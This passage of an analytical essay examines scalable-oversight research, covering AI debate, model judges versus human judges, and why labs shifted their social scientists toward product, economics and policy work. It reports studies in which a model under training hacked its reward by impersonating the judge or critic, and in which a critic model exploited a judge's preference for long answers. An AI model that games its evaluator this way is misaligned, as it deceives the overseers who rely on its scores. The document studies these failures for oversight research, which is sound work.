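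Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal traced the difference to whether the critic was better than the judge at spotting mistakes and whether the judge checked what the critic said. In one of the pairs that failed, they reviewed correct verdicts and found that the judge had done its own checking in 67–82% of them when it had no critic, but in 16–31% when it had one. It had started summarising the critic's claims as if they were testimony. Google DeepMind's human raters had also made mistakes by following an AI's verdict. The two conditions are still a hypothesis because they rest on only five pairs. Nobody trained a model on these labels, so it is also unknown whether they would make good rewards.

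Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, defined the judge as "either a human or a trusted model" and designed a method in which the choice matters less. Two AI consultants start with different answers. In each round they look for the crux, the particular premise or step that they disagree about, and each may then keep its answer or adopt the other's. The judge sees the exchange at the end. If small errors by the judge are ignored, its chance of being right is roughly

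P(both consultants end up right) + q × P(they still disagree)

where q is the judge's chance of picking the right side of a live dispute. In ordinary debate the consultants can never change sides, so the judge's accuracy is simply q.

If both consultants end up right 60% of the time, both end up wrong 15% of the time and they disagree the other 25%, a judge who can only guess is right 72.5% of the time with this method and 50% with debate. A judge who can choose correctly between two answers 80% of the time is right 80% of the time with either method, and a better judge should prefer debate. Jiang and colleagues found 62.1% accuracy for their method and 49.2% for debate when non-expert models judged expert-level questions.

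This approach assumes that the consultants are basically honest, whereas Irving and colleagues designed debate for the case where one of them is not. If the assumption holds, most of the accuracy comes from the consultants, so there is much less reason to study the judge.

Of these three papers from 2026, only *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026), from Google DeepMind, trained a model on a judge's verdicts. It studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model does the scoring that people do in RLHF. The danger is reward hacking, where the model in training learns to get high scores from the judge without getting better at the task.

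The researchers had one model play two roles. As "Alice" it solved a mathematics problem, and as "Bob" it criticised Alice's solution. A weaker model, which did not change during training, then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, her reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the effects of training.

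Without Bob, Alice learned to manipulate the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions included remarks in which she impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and then held. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on the correct answers. The absolute gain is only two points. The stable accuracy matters more, because a company training on questions without known answers can't tell when accuracy starts to fall and training should stop.

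Bob could also cheat. In early trials with no word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, but it also kept him from explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that without a similar restriction, training with debate will probably teach models to exploit the judge.

The word limit is relevant to Irving and Askell's question about debate rules. Machine-learning researchers found a bias in a judge and corrected it with a rule. They didn't need a psychologist because the judge was a model they could run as often as they liked. Their finding about length may or may not hold for people.

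The researchers consider their judge an imperfect analogy for people overseeing superhuman AI, since the judge and the model in training have similar designs and learned from similar data. But they also write that using each generation of models to judge the next is "a natural way that AGI development could proceed" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). If development does proceed that way, the experiment is close to the real situation, and the objection that models are poor proxies for people mostly no longer applies. People would still have to decide whether to trust the judge. In mathematics they can check it against an answer key, but there is none for a research plan or a question about values, and the researchers expect such tasks may behave differently.

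### What a model judge saves

Neither DeepMind paper reports what its models cost to run, but Carro and colleagues, who had both people and models judge the same kind of debate in 2026, reported what they paid people. Participants earned an average of £16.93 an hour for judging a debate and between £10.40 and £19.63 in the other conditions.

The main comparison in the 2024 DeepMind study would have been affordable with human judges. It had 1,152 questions (nine tasks of 128). Judging one debate and two consultancies per question, at ten minutes each, would take 576 hours and cost about £9,750 at the debate rate. Ten minutes is probably too short for graduate-level science, but even three times that cost is small for Google.

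Using people becomes impractical when an experiment has to be rerun with variations. Kenton and colleagues tried fewer rounds, different ways of choosing the arguments, worked examples for the judge, judges that reasoned aloud, debaters who spoke in turn or at once, and answers in the opposite order. Most of these changes made little difference. With people, each rerun would have cost another few thousand pounds and, more importantly, taken weeks of recruiting, so a team would have skipped most of them.

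Carro and colleagues collected 507 decisions from human judges and more than 75,000 from models. If a human session lasts 15 minutes, as it did in Brown University's study of detective stories, it costs about £4.20 at the rate Carro and colleagues paid for debates, and 75,000 sessions would have cost over £300,000. A debate of six 100-word turns plus the instructions is about 1,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read. If a company charges $10 to process a million tokens, one model decision costs about a cent, and 75,000 cost about $750. Even if the real bill was ten times higher, the model judges cost far less than human judges would have. A Swiss safety group covered part of the bill by awarding the project free use of Anthropic's models.

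Using human participants also creates work that the hourly rate doesn't include. The team needed ethics committee approval, had to check each submission by hand, and kept only 507 of about 690 participants after removing those who rushed or failed an attention check.

The argument for using models as judges is even stronger in training. If a run needed 100,000 answers judged, people taking ten minutes per answer would need about 16,700 hours, or a year of full-time work for eight people, and training would have to pause while they worked. The 2018 proposal was to train the judge model on human verdicts, so someone would still have to collect those verdicts and study how reliable they are. Using an off-the-shelf model as judge skips that step, which is the part of the work that most resembles social science.

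### Whether models judge as people do

Some evidence supports using language models in place of human judges. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report that, in a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, strong models agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time, although the models favoured longer answers, their own answers and answers in certain positions. But the models were judging single answers or pairs of answers, and agreement on those judgments doesn't show that an argument would move a model and a person in the same direction.

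Carro and colleagues tested this most directly. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false statement, about ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about. In a pair about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s, the true statement was that the government banned such flights, holding back an existing market. The false one was that it paid for exploratory research and gave up because the idea wasn't viable.

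Participants first said whether they believed the development existed, for example whether anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Their answers split them into roughly equal groups with correct and mistaken general beliefs. They then chose between the two specific statements, gave their confidence, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Other groups talked to a single consultant, answered a question on a related subject after the debate, or discussed the question with other people or with AI judges. Each person took part in only one session, so no one could learn from an earlier debate.

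Eight models also served as judges. Since they could already answer most of the questions, the researchers ran each one with and without an instruction to hold a correct or a mistaken general belief. The table shows the results without the instruction.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (92) | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes, a gain |
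| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes, a gain |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | No |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes, a loss |

The human result rests on just 23 people, out of 92, who changed their minds. Of the 38 who started with the right answer, four gave it up, while 19 of the 54 who started with the wrong answer corrected it, a net gain of 15. That gain is unlikely to be luck (p = 0.028 after correction for the number of tests). People who were guessing again would have abandoned right and wrong answers at about the same rate, so the gain also isn't just a low starting score drifting back towards 50%. The 80 people who talked to a consultant did switch at similar rates, with 18 of the 41 who started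 out right and 16 of the 39 who started out wrong changing their answers. Their accuracy slipped from 51.3% to 48.8%, yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The study is much too small to compare debate with consultancy directly. By the sample-size formula used for the OpenAI debates, telling 57.6% from 48.8% reliably would take about 500 people in each condition, nearly as many as the whole study kept. Debate also did not reliably help people answer a related question afterwards (58.4%, where guessing gives 50%). Accuracy rose most, from 45.8% to 65.3%, when the researchers grouped the judges in threes and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence. The judges in each group had read the same debate separately, and the researchers combined their votes afterwards.

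When researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 which general belief to hold, it became slightly more accurate after a debate if the belief was correct (91.4% to 93.4%) and less accurate if it was mistaken (13.1% to 8.1%). In both cases its answers moved toward the assigned belief. People with a mistaken general belief became more accurate (20.0% to 44.4%), though with 45 of them that change is not significant on its own. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also told what to believe, behaved more like people, and its accuracy over both beliefs rose from 50.3% to 60.1%.

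With these instructions, a researcher using only Gemini 2.5 Pro would have concluded that debate helps people, while one using only Claude Sonnet 4 would have concluded that it doesn't. This is the strongest evidence here against using models in place of human judges, because nobody can know which model resembles people without running the human study too.

Some of the difference comes from the design, though. The models were told to answer from an assigned point of view but also to change it for good reasons, and these instructions may have conflicted. Without an assigned point of view, the models started near the top of the scale, with little room to improve. The small models were also very sensitive to the order of the arguments. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. The 75,000 decisions are also weaker evidence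 than they sound, because they all concern the same 100 pairs of statements, which no expert in the subjects had checked.

Confidence also related to accuracy differently in people and models. After a debate, people's judgments were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 75% of the time when their confidence was at least 85. Copies of Claude with a mistaken belief were less confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones. A lab that used model judges to learn how to weight votes by confidence could easily get the wrong rule for people.

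Carro and colleagues take their results as a warning against fully automated training pipelines. That is fair for the small models, but the table also suggests that a company that only wanted accurate labels for these questions would use a commercial model. People were right 57.6% of the time after a debate, while each of the five commercial models was right at least 78.9% of the time. The comparison favors the models because their training data probably contained the answers, and scalable oversight is meant for questions whose answers aren't in anyone's training data. The DeepMind training experiment is closer to that situation. The model in training soon overtook its judge, and without a critic it learned to deceive the judge.

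### When the substitutes arrived

Earlier attempts at debate research at Anthropic had failed because they lacked coherent debaters, and in 2023 Radhakrishnan still had to find out whether a model as good as Claude 2 could be used. When OpenAI's human debates ended in 2020, OpenAI could not have used a model instead of a person to judge debates about physics puzzles.

For more than two years, then, the labs did little with human judges of debates and had no model to replace them. Something other than replacement by models kept them from returning to that work in 2021 and 2022, and the obvious candidate is the flaw that Barnes and Christiano found.

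The explanation fits much better from 2023 onward, and the clearest sign of this is in the two DeepMind papers, which share four authors. In 2024 the team named a study with human judges as future work. The 2026 paper again uses only model judges, and its list of future directions no longer includes human judges, only tasks that are harder to mark, links to behaviour such as deception, and better debates. The researchers seem to have dropped the human study as they came to think of the overseer as a model.

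Google DeepMind kept studying people's judgments in these years, however, as the work of Bridgers and her colleagues shows. Model judges replaced people in its debate experiments, where researchers wanted to change the rules often and train on the verdicts. The project meant to improve human ratings still used people.

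## What labs now hire social scientists to do

Model judges cost less than human participants, which can explain why an experiment has no human participants, but not why a lab's social scientists study jobs and wellbeing. The usual explanation is that managers and governments wanted this research once chatbots had a mass market. Job notices are a reasonable place to test this, because companies have to describe the work to attract applicants. The notices show strong demand from product and policy teams and little sign of posts for studying judges. But the best-known people in the new posts came from universities, not from oversight teams, so demand better explains what lab social scientists do now than why the oversight experiments stopped.

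### OpenAI's notices of 2019 and 2026

In its 2019 announcement, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, OpenAI said it was hiring social scientists to advance experiments involving only people. It worried that how researchers ask a question changes the answer. For example, people may judge an action differently if the question includes the word "morally", and may choose inconsistently between gambles when the task is complicated. A company that trains models on people's answers needs to know which way of asking gets better answers.

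In late 2026 OpenAI was again advertising for a social scientist, this time a senior one. The job, *Applied Scientist, Product Policy Research & Measurement*, was on the team that writes policies for how people build and use the company's technology.

| | 2019 announcement | Late-2026 notice |
|---|---|---|
| What to find out | How reliably people answer questions about values, and how methods such as debate work with real people | How AI affects wellbeing, learning, social connection, trust and decision-making |
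| What people do in the studies | Judge, or play the part of an AI system | Use OpenAI's products |
| Data | Experiments without any machine learning | Production and behavioural data, linked to experiments or surveys where useful |
| Main skill | Careful design of rigorous experiments | Randomised experiments and credible observational studies |
| Fields | Many, from experimental psychology to law | Empirical social science |
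| Colleagues | Machine-learning researchers | Product and policy teams |
| Use of the results | Better ways of training AI on human judgement | Product and policy decisions, sometimes publications |

The two jobs require much the same skills. The 2026 job also requires analyzing very large datasets and defining the estimand, the exact quantity a study is meant to measure, but a good experimental psychologist could probably do either. The subjects overlap a little too, since trust and decision-making are both on the new list. The main difference is that OpenAI wanted to know in 2019 how people's mistakes would affect its models, and in 2026 it wants to know how its models affect people. A study of how far users trust ChatGPT would still be useful for oversight if it also recorded whether ChatGPT was right.

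An earlier notice, for OpenAI's *Research Scientist, Learning & Cognitive Outcomes*, came closer to the 2019 job. The notice, which had closed by May 2026, sought someone trained in cognitive science, educational psychology or a similar field to find out whether AI systems make people more capable over time. The scientist would run randomised trials with schools and universities, starting with young users. OpenAI also wanted applicants to understand the limits of model-as-judge systems and to know about inter-rater reliability (how far different raters agree). The scientist would have to check a model's marks against people's, which most debate experiments with model judges don't do, but the marks would be for how well students learn.

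OpenAI listed that job under "Go To Market", a term companies usually use for sales, and said the role was not "optimized primarily for publication". Both details suggest the job came from product demand more than a wish for academic credit. Policy concerns probably mattered too. The public policy agenda OpenAI (2026) published in June includes youth safety, AI literacy and the effect of AI on workers. It appeared after the learning job had closed, so it can't have prompted the notice, but the same concerns seem to be behind both.

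### Anthropic's economists and its other social scientists

Anthropic says its Economics team studies and monitors the effects of AI on individuals, firms and economies so that policymakers and the public can prepare. The team's recent work includes an analysis of 207,000 sessions in which scientists used Claude, a model of growth, jobs and wages up to 2030, and an index of the physical tasks that robots can do. The team also built a small market in which copies of Claude traded on people's behalf.

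Anthropic is open about wanting commercial results too. According to its *Research Economist, Economic Research*, the economist's work should shape policy discussions and inform "internal business and product decisions". A copy of the notice posted in February, Anthropic's *Research Economist, Economic Research* (2026), lists a salary of $275,000 to $370,000. Anthropic's *Research Operations, Economic Research* is an advertisement for an organiser to make sure the team's findings lead to policy and commercial outcomes. Anthropic has also advertised for an economist to build macroeconomic models of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape the whole economy, and to publish forecasts of output, productivity and unemployment.

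The duties of these jobs have very little in common with those in the 2019 announcement. Forecasting unemployment and using Claude's usage records to measure which tasks people give it don't require participants. A macroeconomist would probably be no better at running a debate study than a machine-learning researcher, so Anthropic isn't taking an experimenter away from oversight when it hires a macroeconomist.

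The Societal Impacts team is a more plausible competitor for the same social scientists. According to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page, the team measures Claude's effect on how people think, work and relate to one another, and uses the results to improve its models and products. Nearly 81,000 users took part in one of its interview studies. Anthropic describes its oversight work on a different page, *Alignment*, under the heading "Evaluation and oversight". That work consists of testing whether models stay honest and harmless and building safety structures around them.

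In March 2026 Anthropic combined its Societal Impacts team, its economists and the Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests models, into a new Anthropic Institute. The Alignment team was not included. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI's Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society*, the Institute's staff includes economists, social scientists and engineers. Its research agenda, which Anthropic (2026) last updated in May, includes a section on economic diffusion, or how AI spreads through the economy. A psychologist who joins the Institute will therefore work mostly alongside people who study AI's effects, and could still work on oversight, but only by going to another team.

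The economists have come across the oversight problem anyway, in their own company. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked, and human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so employees were building tools to monitor the agents. This management problem is a form of scalable oversight, and it might eventually lead a lab to want the research that Irving and Askell proposed. But the finding only covers how long reading takes, and an experimenter would also want to plant errors in the agents' work and count how many the employees catch.

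Another Anthropic post, *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, offers $100,000 to $167,000 for four months in early 2027 to people with doctorates, or equivalent experience, in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy or law. Anthropic says that many important questions "have no single checkable answer", a difficulty that debate was supposed to ease. To address this, it pays fellows to write tests, marking schemes and training environments for Claude in their own fields.

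In one sample project, a cognitive scientist designs tasks in experimental design and in choosing between models. Ouyang worked on the same thing in 2016, before he joined OpenAI's debate team. In 2019 OpenAI wanted someone with this background to run experiments on human judges, and Anthropic now wants such a person to help train a model that can design experiments. Paying experts is a sensible way to supervise a model only while the experts know more than it does.

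### Counting the mentions of judging

The six recent jobs described so far and five others, all at OpenAI, make eleven notices for work that a social scientist might do, seven from OpenAI and four from Anthropic. At least four of them touch on oversight, judging or the quality of raters:

- The learning scientist needs to understand model judges and agreement between raters.
- Anthropic's fellows may write rubrics, which experts use to mark a model's answers.
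- OpenAI's *Data Scientist, Safety* is for people who will run experiments and improve the process by which humans review cases, among other duties. The teams they would join deal with misalignment but also with fraud and abuse.
- OpenAI has also advertised for a data scientist to look at "human oversight" of AI in decisions about its own staff, such as hiring and promotion.

None of these mentions is about whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. The safety data scientist role comes closest, since Irving and Askell wanted better human review, among other things.

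The remaining notices cover a wide range of work. At OpenAI, the *People Research Scientist* would evaluate the company's programmes for employees, and the *Mixed Methods UX Researcher, Product Policy* would use data on user behaviour to set policy priorities. OpenAI's 2024 notice for a *Policy Research Scientist, Geopolitics* describes a team that measures and forecasts the company's effects on the world, with members whose backgrounds include economics, philosophy and political science.

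Eleven job notices are too few to rule out that a lab has posts for studying judges. OpenAI had 817 openings in early June 2026, so two posts for psychologists to study judges would have been about a quarter of one per cent of the list. The computational cognitive scientist on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the whole field offered at most two such jobs a year, so they would have been easy to miss even when labs were recruiting for them. The notices are better evidence of what labs want many people to do than of what they want one or two to do.

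Job titles can also be misleading, since someone who writes instructions for raters may work under "human data" or "operations". A job ad doesn't show whether the lab hired anyone or what that person went on to do.

### The economists who joined in 2026

Google and Anthropic hired three prominent economics professors between May and July 2026. Google hired Alexander Imas of the University of Chicago, and Anthropic hired Chad Jones of Stanford and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, according to Tiku (2026), *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, in the Washington Post. All three are on leave from their universities. They study AI and the economy, and the companies want them to write for decision-makers in government and business. OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, is also on leave from Duke.

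There is good evidence that policymakers wanted this. Molly Kinder, formerly of the Brookings Institution, told Tiku that lawmakers were reluctant to act without more data on jobs. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research for a time and left in May, said policymakers had approached her at an AI summit in India in February. She had to explain that a worker's conversations with ChatGPT give only partial information. They don't show whether an employer is about to replace that worker with an AI agent. Labs presumably hire economists partly because their existing data can't answer the question governments are asking.

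None of these professors is known to have worked on oversight before, so the companies did not pull them away from it. Imas is a behavioural economist, one of the specialists Askell had asked for in 2018. His background suited him to experiments on judges, but Google recruited him to work on AI and jobs. This doesn't show that he would have wanted to study judges, or that Google looked for anyone who did.

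Tiku's article opens with a different hire, Jacob Tsimerman, a University of Toronto mathematician who announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety division minutes after winning the most prestigious award in his field. This is only one case, but it fits Irving's own turn towards mathematics, and it suggests that a lab may want more safety researchers without wanting psychologists.

### Promises that require experiments on people

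Some of the labs' safety promises require human participants. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI has said it will track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats. Anthropic has made a similar promise about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google about serious cyberattacks. Counterfactual assistance is help beyond what a person could have done without the model, so measuring it means comparing how people do on a task with the model and without it.

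Manipulation is another such risk. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI includes harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most capable models should assess, and Google DeepMind added it to its own safety framework the same year. Testing for it directly requires participants whose beliefs or behaviour might change, and a comparison group that didn't talk to the model.

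Vaccaro and colleagues, who work at MIT, propose a standard design for measuring help with harmful tasks. One group works with ordinary tools such as a search engine, another group has the model as well, and the model also does the task alone. The main result is the uplift ratio:

U = performance of people with the model / performance of people without it

A ratio of 5 means that people did five times as well with the model as without it. If nobody could do the task unaided, the ratio is infinite, and the researchers treat that as a warning that the model has given people an ability they did not have. To see whether the people contributed anything, the researchers instead divide the score of people using the model by the score of whichever did better alone, the people or the model.

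Anthropic's 2022 sandwiching study had the same three conditions: people with the model, people without it, and the model alone. People scored 75% on the exam with the model and 57% without it, an uplift ratio of about 1.3. Compared with the model alone, the ratio was about 1.1. Its tasks were harmless, but an experimenter who could run that study could also run one on uplift, so the two kinds of work compete for the same people.

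Uplift may also be the more attractive problem for a lab with only one or two such people. Vaccaro and colleagues want studies to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be dangerous, instead of the usual 80%. This raises the constant in the sample-size formula used for the OpenAI debates from 7.85 to about 13. If 10% of novices can complete a task alone and 50% can with the model, a ratio of 5, the study needs

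13 × (0.09 + 0.25) / 0.16 ≈ 28

people in each group. Finding out whether debate raises judges' accuracy from 60% to 70%, with the same 95% chance, takes about 585 judgments per condition. An uplift task may occupy a participant for days instead of ten minutes, so the saving is smaller than it looks. But the result bears on a model that the company is about to release, while a debate study mostly concerns models that don't exist yet.

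Even so, the promises have led to few good experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed uplift studies by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and others, and found samples that were too small, missing control groups and methods too different to compare. If the labs had moved their best experimenters from oversight to uplift, these studies should have been better. It seems more likely that the labs had few experimenters to begin with, or did not give them enough time.

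Vaccaro and colleagues note that a large human study can take months, while models change from week to week. Although they argue for more human experiments, they suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores and running human trials only as spot checks or when the prediction is alarming.

They also disagree with the 2019 programme about which human role matters most. They complain that safety evaluations use people mainly as outside judges, or "measurement instruments", and they want researchers to study people as users who might cause harm. They mention that judges have biases and gaps in their knowledge, but they treat this as a reason to study users instead, whereas Irving and Askell treated it as the reason to study judges.

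### Did demand pull people away or add new posts?

Demand for product and policy work could have drawn social scientists away from oversight, or it could mainly have created new posts. If it drew people away, social scientists who had worked on oversight should have moved to other jobs at the same labs, and oversight posts should have become rarer as other posts multiplied. If it mainly created new posts, the total should have grown through outside hiring while the number working on oversight stayed about the same. The share working on oversight would then fall sharply without anyone changing subject. For example, if a lab with one social scientist on oversight and one on policy hires 18 more to study products and jobs, the share on oversight falls from half to 5%.

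The second prediction fits what is known about individuals. Ouyang is the one clear example of a social scientist who went from debate to a product, and he moved with machine-learning colleagues, before ChatGPT. The professors came from universities, as did Deep Ganguli, who built Anthropic's Societal Impacts team after working at Stanford.

Headcount figures are scarce. The news site index.vn reported that the Societal Impacts team had nine people in a company of more than 2,000. That figure is second-hand and predates the Institute. If it is roughly right, the company's whole group for studying social effects was also small until recently, and oversight was not losing out to a large department.

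Some of this work began because the founders thought it mattered, before there was a mass market to study, so chatbots don't seem to have started it all. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, two years after its debate team stopped working. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team also predates ChatGPT. *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, a profile from about December 2025, says Ganguli had built the team over the previous four years, so he must have begun around the end of 2021. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had recruited him for a broad mission of making sure AI "interacts positively with people".

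The growth did come later, and demand is a good explanation for it. OpenAI advertised for a user researcher to be an "early member" of the Product Policy measurement team, in a notice that mentions the GPT store, which OpenAI announced in November 2023. The applied scientist job of late 2026 covers the same subject at a more senior level. The economics professors moved more than three years after ChatGPT's release, when the public had become worried about jobs.

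Other teams may still have hired social scientists before labs' safety teams could recruit them for oversight. A cognitive scientist who might have applied to study judges can now apply to study learning at OpenAI for a base salary of $239,000 to $269,000. The middle of that range is about twice what it would have cost to pay all the participants in Google DeepMind's rater project $20 an hour, so experimenters cost a lab more than the people they study. If hiring by other teams mattered, safety teams should have had vacancies for judge researchers that they couldn't fill. There is no public sign of that, and the Effective Altruism Forum post described strong competition among applicants for very few jobs.

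Google DeepMind was recruiting a cognitive scientist for such work shortly before ChatGPT came out, and in 2025, during the chatbot boom, it published the rater study that Bridgers helped lead. Product demand did not stop the work where a lab's safety team had created a job for studying human judgment.

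## Publication rewards and company reputation

Reputation could have drawn social scientists away from oversight experiments if researchers preferred subjects that earned them credit, or if companies preferred subjects that made them look responsible and avoided those that could embarrass them. Some evidence, mostly from recent years, supports the first explanation. There is serious testimony that companies restrict research to protect their image, but nearly all of it concerns jobs and policy, the subjects that social scientists supposedly moved towards.

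### Where the studies appeared

A small sample of ten studies, five on each side, gives a rough idea of the rewards. It includes only work with a clear place of publication, which leaves out several of the debate experiments.

The first five are lab studies of persuasion, AI use and work. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, trained an AI to mediate discussions between people and published the results in *Science*. Most of the others appeared in less prestigious places. Anthropic published its 2024 measurements of how persuasive language models are on its website, and *LLM Wardens* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, cites the website for them. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) is a preprint, and "How People use ChatGPT" (2025), by OpenAI's chief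 economist and several co-authors, is a working paper. Google itself released its July 2026 report on AI at work.

The other five are human-judge experiments. Khan and colleagues presented theirs at ICML and Carro and colleagues had theirs accepted at NeurIPS, both leading machine-learning conferences. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* circulated as a preprint. Barnes and colleagues described OpenAI's debates in a forum post, and Ought also announced its film-review results on a forum.

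| Where the study appeared | Persuasion, use and work | Human-judge experiments |
|---|---|---|
| General science journal | 1 | 0 |
| Machine-learning conference | 0 | 2 |
| Preprint or working paper | 2 | 1 |
| Own website or forum | 2 | 2 |

The table gives little support to the idea that oversight experiments earn no credit. The difference in general journals is one article, the smallest possible with an odd total. Khan's study, which had co-authors from Anthropic, won a Best Paper award at ICML in 2024, so a lab researcher could win one of the field's main prizes for an experiment with human judges.

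Persuasion research from outside the labs has done better at reaching journals. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues at UK AISI and universities, appeared in *Science* in 2025 and reported experiments with 76,977 people. They had posted a preprint that July, so some of the preprints in the table may also end up in journals. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary, discusses a pair of persuasion studies in *Nature* and *Science*. Newspapers and magazines also cover persuasion. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* is typical, but Quanta Magazine has covered debate research too, including the argument that researchers need to know how people judge arguments.

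How much a publication helps a researcher's career depends on their field. An ICML prize is a large reward for a computer scientist, but a psychology department may hardly know the conference, while everyone there knows *Science*. The economists whom Google and Anthropic hired in 2026 are on leave from their universities, so they still have reason to publish where their own field will read them. These different rewards could explain why machine-learning researchers ran most of the debate experiments. Their conferences reward that work, while social scientists get more recognition for studies of persuasion or jobs.

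Publication rewards explain the original decline less well. In 2020 the debate team published its results as forum posts, while its members' next project, training models on human feedback, produced formal papers, so the difference in credit may have been larger then. But safety researchers of that period often cared little about formal publication. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* cites a 2023 forum post by David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listing the reasons they gave him for not publishing in the usual places: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy. Researchers with these views are unlikely to have dropped debate to improve their publication records.

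### How close persuasion research is to the 2019 questions

Persuasion and debate studies can look almost the same to a participant, who reads arguments written by an AI and then gives an opinion, but they are scored differently. A persuasion study compares people's opinions after the conversation with those of a control group, while a debate study measures whether people moved towards a known right answer. Because a persuasion study doesn't need a right answer, it can use political questions, which often have none, and avoid one of the hardest parts of Irving and Askell's design.

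Persuasion studies can still bear on oversight. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues and checked the accuracy of the models' claims. The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. If that holds when people rate a model's answers during training, the ratings will reward some falsehoods, as Irving and Askell worried.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), from UK AISI, comes closer to addressing a question about debate rules. Its four experiments compared AI systems with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters, across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems were more persuasive even when the experts had chosen their issues, done research and practised for hours. After coaching, though, the experts were as persuasive as an AI limited to human reply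 speed and message length. The researchers concluded that much of the AI's advantage came from supplying more information faster. Google DeepMind similarly found that a model judge favoured long critiques until the team imposed a word limit. It would be worth testing whether a word limit also helps human judges reach the right answer.

A social scientist can study something close to the 2019 agenda, present it as persuasion research and publish it in *Science*. This is the strongest argument for the researchers' side of the reputational explanation. Researchers can apply the same skills to a related question and get more recognition, and they needn't be cynical to respond to that incentive.

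Google DeepMind's manipulation research is also evidence against the idea that labs avoid experiments on people because such experiments are slow, since it shows that a lab was willing to run large ones when it wanted the answer. Its nine studies covered public policy, finance and health, and had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, about 20 times as many as Carro's debate study. The researchers measured how often the model used manipulative tactics and, separately, whether people's beliefs or behaviour changed more than in a control group.

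### Testimony about OpenAI's research

The most direct testimony about companies restricting research comes from people who left OpenAI. Miles Brundage, who has a doctorate on the human and social side of science and technology, led its policy research and then a team that advised on readiness for AGI, before leaving in October 2024. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he struggled to publish on everything he thought important. He considered some limits reasonable in a company, and had helped write OpenAI's, but for him they had "become too much". He also left because he wanted to be less biased and had done much of what he set out to do there, and he said these reasons were hard to rank.

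Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left the following September. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarises a WIRED report, his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. WIRED's sources said that at least one other member of the team had left. Some people told the magazine that OpenAI had grown more cautious about publishing on harms such as job losses and preferred favourable findings, such as one that its tools save users 40 to 60 minutes a day. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that Chatterji, the chief economist, reports to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, who became known for political damage control.

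OpenAI denies suppressing research. A spokesperson told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the team's analysis covers disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in an internal message that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but that as the leading company in AI it is "expected to take agency for the outcomes". These statements are compatible with Cunningham's complaint, because a company can publish more research and still hold back results it dislikes.

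OpenAI also pays for some work it controls less closely. Its Economic Research Collaborators programme brings in university economists part-time to lead their own projects. The programme would be stronger evidence of independence if it were clear who decides whether unwelcome results are published.

### Worries about economists at the labs

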